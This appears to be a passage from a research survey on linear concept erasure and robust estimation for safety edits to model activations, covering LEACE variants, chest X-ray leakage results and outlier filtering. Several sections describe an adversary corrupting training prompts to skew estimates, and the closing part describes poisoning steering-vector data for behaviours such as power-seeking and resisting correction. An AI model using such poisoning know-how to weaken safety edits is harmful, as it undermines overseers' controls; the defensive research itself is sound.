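K-means finds as many clusters as we ask for in almost any data. If we ask for two clusters in data from a single standard bell curve, it splits the data at zero and puts the centres at about −0.8 and 0.8. These clusters account for 64% of the variance, although there is no gap between them.

A high AUROC doesn't require a gap either. Suppose we label every value above 1 in the same bell curve "violent". The value then separates violent from non-violent examples perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the distribution still has one peak.

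Even groups that come from different distributions can merge. Two equally common groups with bell curves of the same width form a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly that distance, the AUROC for telling the groups apart is 0.92.

We can apply this to the ten categories of harm if we assume that scores inside and outside each category follow bell curves of equal width. The AUROC for hate, 0.972, then means that the curves are 2.7 standard deviations apart, measured between their centers. But only 18% of the test prompts involved hate, so the smaller curve makes a shoulder on the larger one instead of a second peak. Only criminal planning, which covers half of the prompts and has an AUROC of 0.961, would produce two peaks, and the density between them would be only about an eighth lower than at the peaks.

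The weak alignment between the harmfulness and refusal directions is even less informative about the number of clusters, because a single Gaussian in thousands of dimensions can vary along many unrelated directions.

### Testing for several modes

One test for clusters inside a class is to fit a single Gaussian and a mixture of several to half of the class, then compare how much probability each assigns to the other half. The comparison has to use held-out data because the mixture can always fit the training half at least as well. The test also requires reducing the dimension first, because even in 50 dimensions, where one Gaussian has 1,325 parameters, a mixture of ten has 13,259, which is too many to estimate from most sets of labelled prompts.

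Heavy tails can also make a mixture fit better than a single Gaussian. If one vector in a hundred is ten times longer than the rest, a narrow Gaussian combined with a wide one at the same centre will fit much better, even though the data has only one peak. We should therefore also fit a single heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, and check whether the mixture's centres are far apart compared with the spread around them.

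The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan published in 1985, remains reliable when data have heavy tails. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of a set of numbers and that of the closest distribution with one peak. The test works on one direction at a time, and clusters, like heavy tails, would usually not show up along random directions. It is better to test along the line between two cluster centres or the direction of a category readout.

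As when measuring kurtosis, we have to choose the direction on one half of the data and run the dip test on the other. With 400 linearly independent vectors in 4,096 dimensions, we can split the vectors into two groups at random and still find a direction along which each group projects to its own single point. If we ran the dip test on those same vectors, we would find two very sharp modes in pure noise. Even on held-out data, the dip test misses groups that overlap enough to form one peak.

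We can also cluster two random halves of the data separately, then use each set of centres to assign a third set of examples. If the clusters are real, the two assignments should mostly agree. If the data form one round cloud, k-means can cut it equally well in any direction, so the assignments will differ. But k-means will cut a long, thin cloud across its long axis every time, so agreement alone does not prove that the data have several modes.

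All of these results need a baseline. The simplest is to draw the same number of examples from a single Gaussian with the real class's mean and covariance, then run the whole procedure on them. A larger gain in held-out probability, a larger dip and better agreement in the real data than in the simulated data would be evidence for clusters.

An edit can work even if a concept has several modes. If harmless requests form the same clusters as harmful ones, all shifted by the same vector, LEACE still makes the two classes identical. Problems arise when the shift differs between clusters.

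### An attribute that points both ways

Suppose harmful and harmless requests are each half questions and half commands. One embedding coordinate follows N(0, 1) for all harmless requests, N(2, 1) for harmful questions and N(−2, 1) for harmful commands.

If we know that a request is a question, a threshold at 1 classifies 84% correctly, and a threshold at −1 does the same for commands. But harmful requests overall have a mean of zero, halfway between 2 and −2, and so do harmless ones. Shifting by the difference in means therefore moves nothing, and LEACE leaves every vector unchanged. A linear probe trained on all the requests together would also be at chance. A developer could conclude that the coordinate contains nothing about harm.

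A nonlinear probe can do better without being given the group. Harmful values tend to lie further from zero, so a classifier that uses the distance from zero classifies 78% correctly.

Matching the variances helps only a little. Harmful requests have a variance of 5 in this coordinate and harmless ones have a variance of 1, so the edit divides harmful values by √5. The harmful values then cluster around 0.89 in questions and −0.89 in commands, with a standard deviation of 0.45 in each group. A classifier that is given the group is still right 77% of the time.

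He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the general rule behind this cancellation. Let z be 1 for examples with the attribute and 0 for the others, and let q be the share of examples in group 1. For each group, let c be the covariance between the vectors and z within the group, r the share of examples with the attribute, and m the mean vector. Then

Cov(h, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(m₁ − m₀)

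LEACE makes the left side zero. In the example, the left side is already zero because the within-group covariances are +0.5 and −0.5 and the attribute is equally common in both groups. In general, LEACE removes at most one direction for a binary attribute, so it cannot remove both within-group covariances if they point along different lines.

If the attribute is more common in one group and the groups still have different means after the edit, the last term is not zero, so at least one within-group covariance must be non-zero to cancel it. If these groups are the classes of a task, such as diagnoses, an edit therefore cannot keep a linear signal for the task and also remove the attribute linearly both overall and within each class.

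### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. In their scenario, a hospital shares embeddings instead of images so others can train models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. They used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

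If a diagnostic score averages 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, with or without a tube, then images with a tube average 0.88 and the others 0.11. Global erasure has to make these two averages equal. If the edit still separates the diagnoses by 1, it must lower the score by 0.77 for images with a tube. A pneumothorax with a tube then scores only 0.23 more than a healthy lung without one, instead of 1 more. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an unusually low score now indicates a tube.

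Anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess from it whether a patient has the tube, with an AUROC of 0.886. He and colleagues call this imputation and consider it permitted, since the hospital means to let recipients detect pneumothorax. They count anything the embedding adds beyond the diagnosis as leakage, and measure it by the AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis.

Their main embeddings came from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. In each of five rounds, they fitted the eraser and the diagnostic probes on some patients, trained the attackers on others and tested everything on a third set. The attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network, and they used the result from whichever did better on validation data. In the within-diagnosis test, attackers also received the true diagnosis. TC-LEACE, in the last column, is a remedy He and colleagues propose.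 All figures are AUROCs.

| Target and method | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

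The embeddings edited with LEACE would pass two common checks. A linear probe for the tube necessarily scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new patients, the attacker who sees only the embedding reaches 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. But attackers can still tell fairly well which patients with the same diagnosis have had a tube.

LEACE also made pneumothorax harder to detect, mostly in treated patients. The linear probe's AUROC for distinguishing an untreated pneumothorax from an image with neither condition fell from 0.886 to 0.808. For a treated pneumothorax, it fell from 0.949 to about 0.61. A hospital that checked only the overall figure would not see how much larger the drop was for treated patients. The neural network lost little, so most of the diagnostic information remained in a nonlinear form.

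He and colleagues derive a formula for this damage. Let β be the difference between the two shares, here 0.77. Assume that the score follows bell curves of equal width and separates the diagnoses by Δ standard deviations, with or without a tube. If Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, the AUROC for a treated pneumothorax against an image with neither condition becomes

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

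after global erasure. If we take Δ from the unedited AUROC of 0.886 for untreated patients, the formula gives 0.61, about what they observed. Their fuller estimate of the loss on pairs of images that differ in both diagnosis and tube was somewhat too high, at 0.146 compared with a measured 0.128. Both calculations need only the unedited embeddings and the labels, so a developer can make them before choosing an edit.

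### Protecting the task with SPLINCE

An obvious response is to tell the eraser which information to keep. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with an edit now known as SPLINCE, which they first called SPLICE. Let z be the concept and y the task label. SPLINCE is the linear map P, applied to centred vectors, that changes them least on average while meeting two conditions:

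P Cov(h, z) = 0 and P Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

LEACE imposes only the first condition. For a binary concept, both edits subtract a multiple of the difference in means, δ, from each vector, but they calculate the multiple differently. SPLINCE calculates it so that it has zero covariance with the task.

For example, take two-dimensional vectors that are already whitened and centred. Suppose the concept's covariance points along (1, 0) and the task's along (0.6, 0.8). LEACE deletes the first coordinate:

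(h₁, h₂) → (0, h₂)

This shortens the task's covariance from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). SPLINCE refills the first coordinate from the second:

(h₁, h₂) → (0.75h₂, h₂)

The task's covariance is (0.6, 0.8) again, and the concept's is still zero. But the vectors move more, with an average squared movement of 1.56 instead of 1. In general, if the two whitened directions have cosine c, this average is 1/(1 − c²) times that of LEACE. It is more than five times as large at c = 0.9, and no solution exists when the directions coincide.

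Both edited vectors in the example depend only on h₂, so SPLINCE keeps no information that LEACE loses. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier retrained on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either edit. SPLINCE can help when the classifier is trained with such a penalty, or when the next layer is frozen and still uses the first coordinate for part of the task signal. The next layer is usually frozen when we edit inside a language model.

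SPLINCE does not resolve the conflict between global and within-group erasure. It is designed to keep the linear signal for the task, so if the task and the concept are associated, some of the concept must remain linearly readable within at least one class of the task. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that results for retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

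### Erasing within each group

He and colleagues change the target of the edit instead. Their task-conditional version of LEACE, TC-LEACE, makes the attribute's means equal within each diagnosis but not overall. It computes the two within-group covariances c₀ and c₁, whitens them, and deletes the directions they span:

h′ = m + W⁻¹(I − P)W(h − m)

As in LEACE, W is the whitening matrix and m is the overall mean. P is the projection onto the span of Wc₀ and Wc₁, so the edit removes up to two directions instead of one. Fitting the edit requires both labels for every example, but afterwards the same map applies to every vector without labels. In the example with questions and commands, TC-LEACE would delete the coordinate that LEACE leaves unchanged.

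On the X-rays, the linear probe's loss on pneumothorax was 0.176 with LEACE and 0.042 with TC-LEACE. Its AUROC for treated patients was about 0.89 with TC-LEACE, compared with 0.61 with LEACE. Leakage within a diagnosis was about the same after both edits, so TC-LEACE improved on LEACE almost entirely by doing less damage.

TC-LEACE protects privacy less well because it deliberately keeps the link between tubes and diagnoses, which makes the tube easier to infer from the embedding alone (0.857 compared with 0.804). That is acceptable if recipients may know the diagnosis anyway. TC-LEACE would be a poor choice for a hiring classifier that must not favour men in any way, since the edited vectors would still reveal gender through profession.

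It also needs enough examples of every combination. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, and each fit used about 100 of them to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. In patients without a pneumothorax, logistic regression detected the tube slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

In a later analysis, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that the hospital would release, which removes this source of error. Logistic regression scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The neural network's within-diagnosis AUROC was 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. So TC-LEACE reduces leakage when its estimates are accurate, but it doesn't stop nonlinear attackers.

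An edit that uses each image's attribute label did much worse. This method, which other researchers had proposed for X-ray embeddings, subtracts the overall mean difference from the embedding of every image with a tube. Part of that difference reflects the diagnosis, so subtracting it makes these images easier to tell apart from others with the same diagnosis. The neural network's within-diagnosis AUROC rose from 0.877 on unedited embeddings to 0.944. Quirke and Belrose saw a similar backfire when they used known labels to edit images.

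To see how general the results are, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs and four image models. The attributes in most pairs are only weakly associated. After LEACE, the average within-group AUROC was still between 0.860 and 0.900 across the models. But the attackers did about as well without group information, so most of their success probably comes from ordinary nonlinear leakage rather than anything specific to groups.

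Among the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear probe's loss on pairs of images that differ in both attributes. Among the third with the weakest associations, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes an extra direction. The improvement across all 85 attribute pairs did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance. The extra labels are therefore worth collecting mainly when the attribute and the task are strongly associated. A developer can estimate the strength of that association from a small labelled sample before fitting any edit.

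## How estimation errors become leakage or damage

Developers never know the true mean and covariance of a class, so they fit their edits to estimates. An error in the estimated difference between class means can leave the concept readable, while an error in the covariance only makes the edit larger than necessary. Robust estimators can limit both errors when some examples are extreme or corrupted, but they can't make up for having too few examples, which is often the bigger problem when each vector has several thousand numbers.

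### Errors in the two-class eraser

With hats for estimates, the two-class form of LEACE is

h′ = h − δ̂ âᵀ(h − m̂), with âᵀδ̂ = 1

where â depends on δ̂ and the estimated covariance Σ̂. Before the edit, the true class means differ by δ. After it, they differ by

r = δ − δ̂(âᵀδ)

If δ̂ is correct, then âᵀδ = 1 and r = 0, whatever covariance was used to compute â. *LEACE* proves the general result that an affine edit removes all linear information about the labels exactly when its matrix sends the covariance between vectors and labels to zero. The covariance of the vectors only determines which of these edits is smallest.

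An error in m̂ adds the same vector to every representation. A newly trained probe can't use this constant shift to tell representations apart, but the shift may change the output of the model's next layer.

Now suppose that δ̂ = δ + e. Substituting gives

r = −(e − δ̂ âᵀe)

The mean difference that remains is therefore the estimation error, passed through the eraser and reversed in sign. If δ̂ is wrong only in length, the eraser still removes the whole mean difference. In the earlier case, where one pair in five had swapped labels, â grows to compensate for the shorter δ̂, and the eraser works as before. A difference-in-means shift doesn't compensate for this error and would move the toxic class only 60% of the way.

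Errors in direction do cause leakage. With plain projection, where â is parallel to δ̂, the mean difference that remains after the edit has length ‖δ‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between δ̂ and δ. A cosine of 0.9 between them leaves 44% of the mean difference in place. If the classes are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and means 2 apart, the best classifier gets 84% right before the edit and 67% after it. With a cosine of 0.99, the best classifier still gets 56% right after the edit.

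A linear probe can't detect this leakage in the data used to fit the edit, because the edit makes the sample means exactly equal there. This is why logistic regression on the chest X-rays could detect a tube after TC-LEACE only in new patients.

### Outliers in the covariance

Let δ = (1, 1), and let the covariance of all the vectors together be the identity. Then â = (0.5, 0.5), and the edit subtracts (x₁ + x₂)/2 times δ from each centred vector (x₁, x₂).

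Suppose that 2% of the vectors in each class have a second coordinate of +20 or −20. The class means stay the same, but the variance of x₂ rises to about 9. Σ̂ is then diag(1, 9) instead of the identity, so Σ̂⁻¹δ is (1, 1/9) and â is (0.9, 0.1). The edit therefore subtracts (0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂)δ.

The weights still add up to one, so the class means still become equal. But the average squared movement of an ordinary vector rises from 1 to 1.64. The edited vector is (x₁ − x₂) times (0.1, −0.9), whereas the correct edit gives (x₁ − x₂) times (0.5, −0.5). Both versions contain the same information, so a classifier retrained without regularisation would do equally well on either. A frozen layer, however, would receive a second coordinate with a variance of 1.62 instead of 0.5.

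Whether diag(1, 9) is an error depends on where the outliers come from. If they are corrupted examples that never occur in use, the edit moves every real vector further than necessary. If they are genuine, 9 is the true variance and LEACE's edit is a reasonable tradeoff, because it moves 98% of the vectors somewhat further to avoid moving the other 2% a very long way. Including the outliers, the average squared movement is 1.8 with the weights (0.9, 0.1) and 5 with equal weights.

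### A rare group in the mean

If neutral text is at 0, 95% of the toxic class is at 2 and the other 5% is at 20, the toxic mean is 2.9. Subtracting the mean moves the main toxic group to −0.9, which is 0.9 past neutral text, and leaves the rare group at 17.1. Subtracting the median, which is 2, would put the main group exactly on neutral text and leave the rare group at 18.

Shifting by the median works much better against a flexible probe than shifting by the mean. If the values have a standard deviation of 1 around each point, the median rises only to 2.07. The best classifier then gets about 68% right after a shift by the mean and 53% after a shift by the median. Most of the accuracy above chance that remains after the median shift comes from the rare group, which no constant shift could move back into place without misplacing the rest.

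However, only shifting by the mean makes the class means equal. After shifting by the median, they still differ by about 0.8, so a linear predictor beats a constant guess. A robust estimate can therefore break linear guardedness while removing more of the concept from nearly every example. A developer has to choose between these aims if the rare group is genuine, but the median is the better estimate if the group is contamination.

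The choice of estimator doesn't matter when both classes have the same shape. If 5% of neutral text also sits 18 above the rest, the means and the medians both differ by 2. When one class is a shifted copy of the other, any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data gives the right difference, because its bias is the same in both classes and cancels.

The overshoot would not affect an eraser, since it is an error only in length. But outliers seldom lie exactly along the concept direction, so they usually change the estimate's direction too. If the main group is at (2, 0) and the rare 5% are contaminated examples at (2, 20), δ̂ is (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). Projecting out (2, 1) leaves a mean difference of (0.4, −0.8), about 45% of the original length.

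### Heavy tails and the median of means

Even without corrupted examples, the sample mean is less reliable for heavy-tailed data than its standard error suggests. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, compare what it guarantees with and without Gaussian-like tails. Let σ be the standard deviation, n the number of examples and τ the probability of a larger error than the bound allows. For Gaussian data, the error is at most

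σ √(2 log(2/τ) / n)

If we know only that the variance is finite, the best general guarantee is roughly

σ / √(nτ)

With 400 examples and τ = 0.001, the bounds are about 0.2σ and 1.6σ. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, an error that happens once in a thousand samples will affect about four coordinates per fit, on average.

The median of means gets close to the Gaussian guarantee using only a finite variance. We divide the examples into k blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages. Each average is within two of its own standard errors of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the blocks are, and the probability of that falls exponentially with k. With about 8 log(1/τ) blocks, the error is at most

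σ √(32 log(1/τ) / n)

For 400 examples and τ = 0.001, this gives 56 blocks and a bound of 0.74σ, less than half the bound for the sample mean. At τ = 0.01 the bound is 0.61σ, worse than the sample mean's 0.5σ, so the guarantee helps only when failures must be very rare.

The block size also affects whether the method counts a rare group or treats it as noise. In the example with values at 2 and 20, a block of 10 usually contains no value of 20, so the median of the block averages is close to 2. A block of 20 typically contains one, so the median is 2.9.

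### From one coordinate to many

For a Gaussian vector with covariance Σ, the error of the sample mean is at most

√(tr Σ / n) + √(2 λ log(1/τ) / n)

where tr Σ is the total variance and λ is the largest variance in any direction. Only the second term grows as we ask for more certainty, and λ can be far smaller than tr Σ. Taking the median of means separately in each coordinate loses this advantage, because its bound multiplies the total variance by log(d/τ).

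Lugosi and Mendelson recover the Gaussian form, up to constant factors, with a tournament between candidate points. Point a defeats point b if the examples are closer to a, in average squared distance, in more than half of the blocks. With high probability, the true mean defeats every point that is far from it. The estimator therefore chooses the point whose undefeated rivals all lie as close to it as possible. Its error is at most the larger of

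960 √(tr Σ / n) and 240 √(λ log(2/τ) / n)

They chose these constants to keep the proof simple. The theorem also requires 200 log(2/τ) blocks, which is 1,521 at τ = 0.001, more than the number of labelled examples behind many edits. *Robust, sub-Gaussian mean estimators in metric spaces* (Bartl, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound with the same two variance terms for a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. That bound also holds when a known share of the examples is corrupted.

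Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the tournament. Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, give a much simpler estimator for data whose effective dimension, tr Σ / λ, is large:

1. Make a rough estimate. Compute the coordinate-wise median of means from a fraction γ of the examples.
2. Remove the far points. Drop the t examples furthest from the rough estimate.
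3. Correct the estimate. Add up the differences between the remaining examples and the rough estimate, leaving out those used in step 1. Divide by n and add the result to the rough estimate.

The method works because the average of many bounded, independent high-dimensional vectors behaves much like an average of Gaussian vectors. Removing a few extreme examples makes the data bounded and barely changes the mean. The error is then at most (1 + O(γ)) √(tr Σ / n), which is nearly the best possible even for Gaussian data.

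Lee and Valiant didn't try to optimise the constants in their theorem. Even at the most lenient settings it allows (γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01), the theorem requires about 28 billion examples and an effective dimension of 118 million. No safety edit comes close to that. The procedure may still work on smaller samples, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Contaminated examples

More data eventually averages out heavy tails but not contamination. In Peter Huber's 1964 model, each example comes from the intended distribution with probability 1 − ε and from another, arbitrary distribution with probability ε. Random text mixed into a toxic training set fits this description. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) mostly considers a stronger adversary, who inspects the examples and then replaces a share ε of them. This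 is closer to an attacker who chooses which training prompts to change.

If the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than order ε, even with unlimited data, because an adversary can contaminate two Gaussians whose means differ by about ε so that they become identical. If we know only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the limit rises to order σ√ε. At ε = 0.05, √ε is about 0.22, more than four times ε.

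The values at 2 and 20 show where the square root comes from. The mean is 2.9 if the 5% of values at 20 are genuine, and 2 if they are contamination. The data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which mean is right. If the values at 20 are genuine, the standard deviation is 3.9, so the gap of 0.9 between the means is 0.23 standard deviations, close to √0.05.

This example is hard because the rare group is all on one side. Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026), in *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise*, prove that contamination causes a squared error of order εσ² when the noise is only assumed to have finite variance, but of order ε²σ², the same as for Gaussian noise, when it is also symmetric. A lopsided tail, such as a small cluster of unusual threats, therefore makes contamination more harmful, while heavy tails that extend equally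 in both directions need not, provided there are enough examples.

In high dimensions, the obvious methods fall well short of these limits. A Gaussian vector with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 lies about √4096 = 64 from its mean. Suppose an attacker places 5% of the toxic examples at this distance, all in the same direction. We can't detect them by their distance from the mean, because it is typical, yet they move the sample mean by 0.05 × 64 = 3.2. If the true class means are 2 apart and the attacker's direction is perpendicular to the concept, projecting out the estimated difference lowers the best classifier's accuracy only from 84% to 80%.

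The coordinate-wise median can be even less accurate than the mean. Suppose the attacker shifts examples along the diagonal, so that each corrupted example is 1 higher in every coordinate. The mean of each coordinate rises by 0.05, but the median rises by 0.066, which gives an error of 4.2 over 4,096 coordinates. Diakonikolas and Kane note that both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the examples, can have errors of order ε√d. The Tukey median, a point chosen to be central in every direction at once, avoids the factor of √d for Gaussian data, but computing it is intractable in general.

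### Filtering

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found an efficient way to avoid this problem in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). Their filter checks for outliers as a group instead of one at a time.

If a share ε of the examples moves the mean by Δ in some direction, those examples must lie, on average, about Δ/ε from the mean of the others in that direction. This adds about Δ²/ε to the variance there. In the attack above, Δ is 3.2 and ε is 0.05, so the variance rises from 1 to nearly 200. Outliers in random directions may be impossible to identify, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel, so we can leave them in.

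The filter assumes that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction, or that we have rescaled them so that they do. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining examples.
2. Find the direction in which they vary most, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the examples onto that direction, remove those further from the median than Gaussian tails would explain, and start again.

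The rule in step 4 also removes some clean examples, but it is meant to remove more bad examples than clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if no direction has an unusually large variance, the sample mean must be close to the true mean, so it is safe to stop in step 3.

The proof requires the clean examples to be stable, meaning that even after we delete any share ε of them, their mean stays close to the true mean and their variance stays close to 1 in every direction. This takes on the order of d/ε² examples for distributions with Gaussian-like tails, and about d/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, for distributions with only bounded variance. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, that is about 1.6 million and 82,000 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

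Filtering can also deal with heavy tails. According to *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020), if we first average the examples in blocks and then filter the averages, the error is, up to a constant factor,

√(tr Σ / n) + √(λε) + √(λ log(1/τ) / n)

The terms measure sampling noise, contamination and the price of certainty. Which of them dominates depends mostly on the effective dimension.

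### A few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions

With 400 examples, 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.001, the three terms are 3.2, 0.22 and 0.13, ignoring constants. Sampling noise (3.2) is more than ten times as large as the unavoidable effect of contamination (0.22), and no robust estimator can reduce that noise.

An edit fails with this much noise. With 400 examples of each class and true means 2 apart, the error in δ̂ has a length of about 4.5. The cosine between δ̂ and δ is only 0.40, so projecting out δ̂ leaves 92% of the mean difference, and the best classifier still labels 82% of examples correctly. Raising the cosine to 0.99 would take about 100,000 examples of each class.

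Estimation is probably easier with real activations, because their variance is spread unevenly over directions. If the total variance, tr Σ, were 50 and the largest variance in any direction, λ, were 1, the sampling term would fall to 0.35 and the cosine would be about 0.97. The contamination term would still be 0.22, so the two errors would be comparable. A developer can estimate tr Σ and λ from unlabelled text before choosing between robust estimation and more labels.

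The guarantee for filtering doesn't apply here. It assumes stability, which requires a variance near 1 in every direction, and with so few vectors the variance is zero in most directions.

The filter's stopping rule also fails in these conditions, which Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. The standard implementation stops when the largest variance is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.69 at ε = 0.1. For n vectors of clean Gaussian data with d coordinates, the largest sample variance is about (1 + √(d/n))². That is 4 when n equals d, and 17.6 for 400 vectors with 4,096 coordinates. So the filter flags a direction as suspicious every time and keeps deleting examples until hardly any remain.

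Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

where they set t = 10 to allow for chance. The table shows the average distance from the true mean for Gaussian data with 500 dimensions, of which they had corrupted 10%. Quantum entropy scoring is a variant of filtering that scores outliers along many high-variance directions at once. Projected gradient descent instead looks for weights on the examples that make the largest variance small.

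| Estimator | 500 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filtering, standard threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filtering, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, standard threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.08 | 1.68 |

Sampling noise alone would put the mean of the clean examples off by about 1.05 with 500 examples and 1.67 with 200, so both filters removed nearly all the effect of the contamination with the new threshold. They took less than a second, while projected gradient descent took more than a minute.

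The new threshold lets weaker attacks through. For 400 vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the threshold is about 22. If 5% of the examples move the mean by half a standard deviation, they add only about 5 to the true variance in the direction of that shift, so the filter would probably miss them.

In the same kind of test, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and a simplified Lee–Valiant estimator did much worse than filtering when the outliers formed a tight cluster at the typical distance from the mean. At high levels of corruption, they seemed to do worse than the sample mean. The median of means did surprisingly well with moderate corruption. No method beat the sample mean when Anderson and Phillips deleted the most extreme examples in one direction instead of adding false ones. A developer who collects toxic comments from a site that has already removed the worst ones has this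 problem.

The accuracy of filtering also depended on the shape of the clean data. When the clean data followed a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails, filtering was more accurate than the mean of the clean examples because it also removed the error caused by genuine extremes. With Laplace tails, it only matched the clean mean. Most tails that researchers have measured across inputs are no heavier than Laplace, so robust estimators may not be much more accurate than the mean on uncorrupted activations.

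Clustered data caused more trouble. When the clean data came from three separate Gaussians, the filter became much less accurate as contamination increased. Anderson and Phillips suggest that the filter may have deleted a whole clean cluster. If that cluster contained the threats in a toxic class, the edit would be fitted only to the rest of the class.

They also tried embeddings of the word "field" from four language models, with 400 sentences about farmland as the clean data and sentences about academic fields as contamination. Filtering with the new threshold failed badly, even on the clean sentences. The method requires a known covariance, but the researchers had rescaled only its overall size. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the filter probably flagged ordinary variation as contamination. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the clean mean, but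 only with an added rule that stops it once it has removed twice the expected share of outliers. That limit is worth adding to any filter because it caps how much genuine data a wrong assumption can delete.

### Robust estimates of the covariance

A robust covariance gives less weight to extreme vectors. Couillet, Pascal and Silverstein (2012), in *Robust Estimates of Covariance Matrices in the Large Dimensional Regime*, study a family of estimators that Ricardo Maronna proposed in 1976. For centred vectors x₁, …, xₙ with d coordinates, the estimate C solves

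C = (1/n) Σᵢ u(xᵢᵀC⁻¹xᵢ / d) xᵢxᵢᵀ

The argument of u measures how far out a vector lies relative to C, and u decreases as that distance grows. Since C appears on both sides of the equation, we start with C as the identity matrix, compute the weights, update C, and repeat until C stops changing.

David Tyler's version uses u(s) = 1/s. Multiplying a vector by 10 multiplies xᵢxᵢᵀ by 100 and divides its weight by 100, so only the vector's direction matters. This suits data in which a few vectors are much longer than the rest. In the earlier example, where 2% of the vectors had ±20 in the second coordinate, the ordinary covariance was diag(1, 9). Tyler's estimate is proportional to about diag(1, 1.09), which gives â = (0.52, 0.48), almost the same as without outliers. The method determines the covariance only up to a constant factor, which cancels in â.

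These estimators will probably work less well in high dimensions. They need more examples than dimensions, because otherwise C has no inverse. *From Suppression to Repair* blends a multiple of the identity into its ordinary covariance. Doing the same here would make C invertible, but it would also pull the edit towards plain projection.

The other reason is that there may be nothing to correct. Couillet and colleagues prove that if the vectors are linear mixtures of independent coordinates with enough finite moments, Maronna's estimate approaches a multiple of the ordinary sample covariance as n and d grow together. This happens because all the vectors end up at nearly the same distance from the center and so get nearly the same weight. A robust covariance can therefore help only when some vectors are unusually far out. Vector lengths seem to vary a good deal in GPT-2 and ModernBERT, so it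 may help with text models. But neither estimator would give less weight to an attacker's cluster at the typical distance.

Methods that handle adversarial corruption need far more data. Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, describe an algorithm by Novikov that needs at least d² log⁵(d)/ε² examples, up to a constant. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² alone is about 1.7 billion. They also prove that nearly the best possible error is achievable for Gaussian data when the covariance has a known structure, such as sparsity, but they don't give a fast algorithm for achieving it. Their proof assumes that less than 1/32 of the examples are corrupt, or less than 1/64 if the mean is unknown.

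An edit tolerates errors in the covariance estimate Σ̂ better than errors in its other estimates. A large, varied sample of unlabelled text would probably improve Σ̂ more than using a robust estimator on a few hundred labelled prompts. Collecting and cleaning labelled prompts matters most for δ̂, because errors in δ̂ directly cause leakage.

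## Experiments with corrupted training examples

Anderson and colleagues deliberately corrupted the training examples for language models' steering vectors in three ways. They found that the vectors keep most of their effect when 10–20% of the examples are corrupted, but can deteriorate quickly beyond that. Random text and swapped labels mostly shorten the vector, while examples of another behaviour also change its direction. A shorter vector weakens a shift but not a projection, which depends only on the vector's direction.

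The researchers used three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) and six behaviours from question sets published by Anthropic: coordinating with other AI systems, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive and resisting correction. Each example pairs an answer that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't. For each behaviour, they corrupted up to 40% of 800 pairs, fitted the vector on all 800, and tested it on 200 others. They ran every experiment three times.

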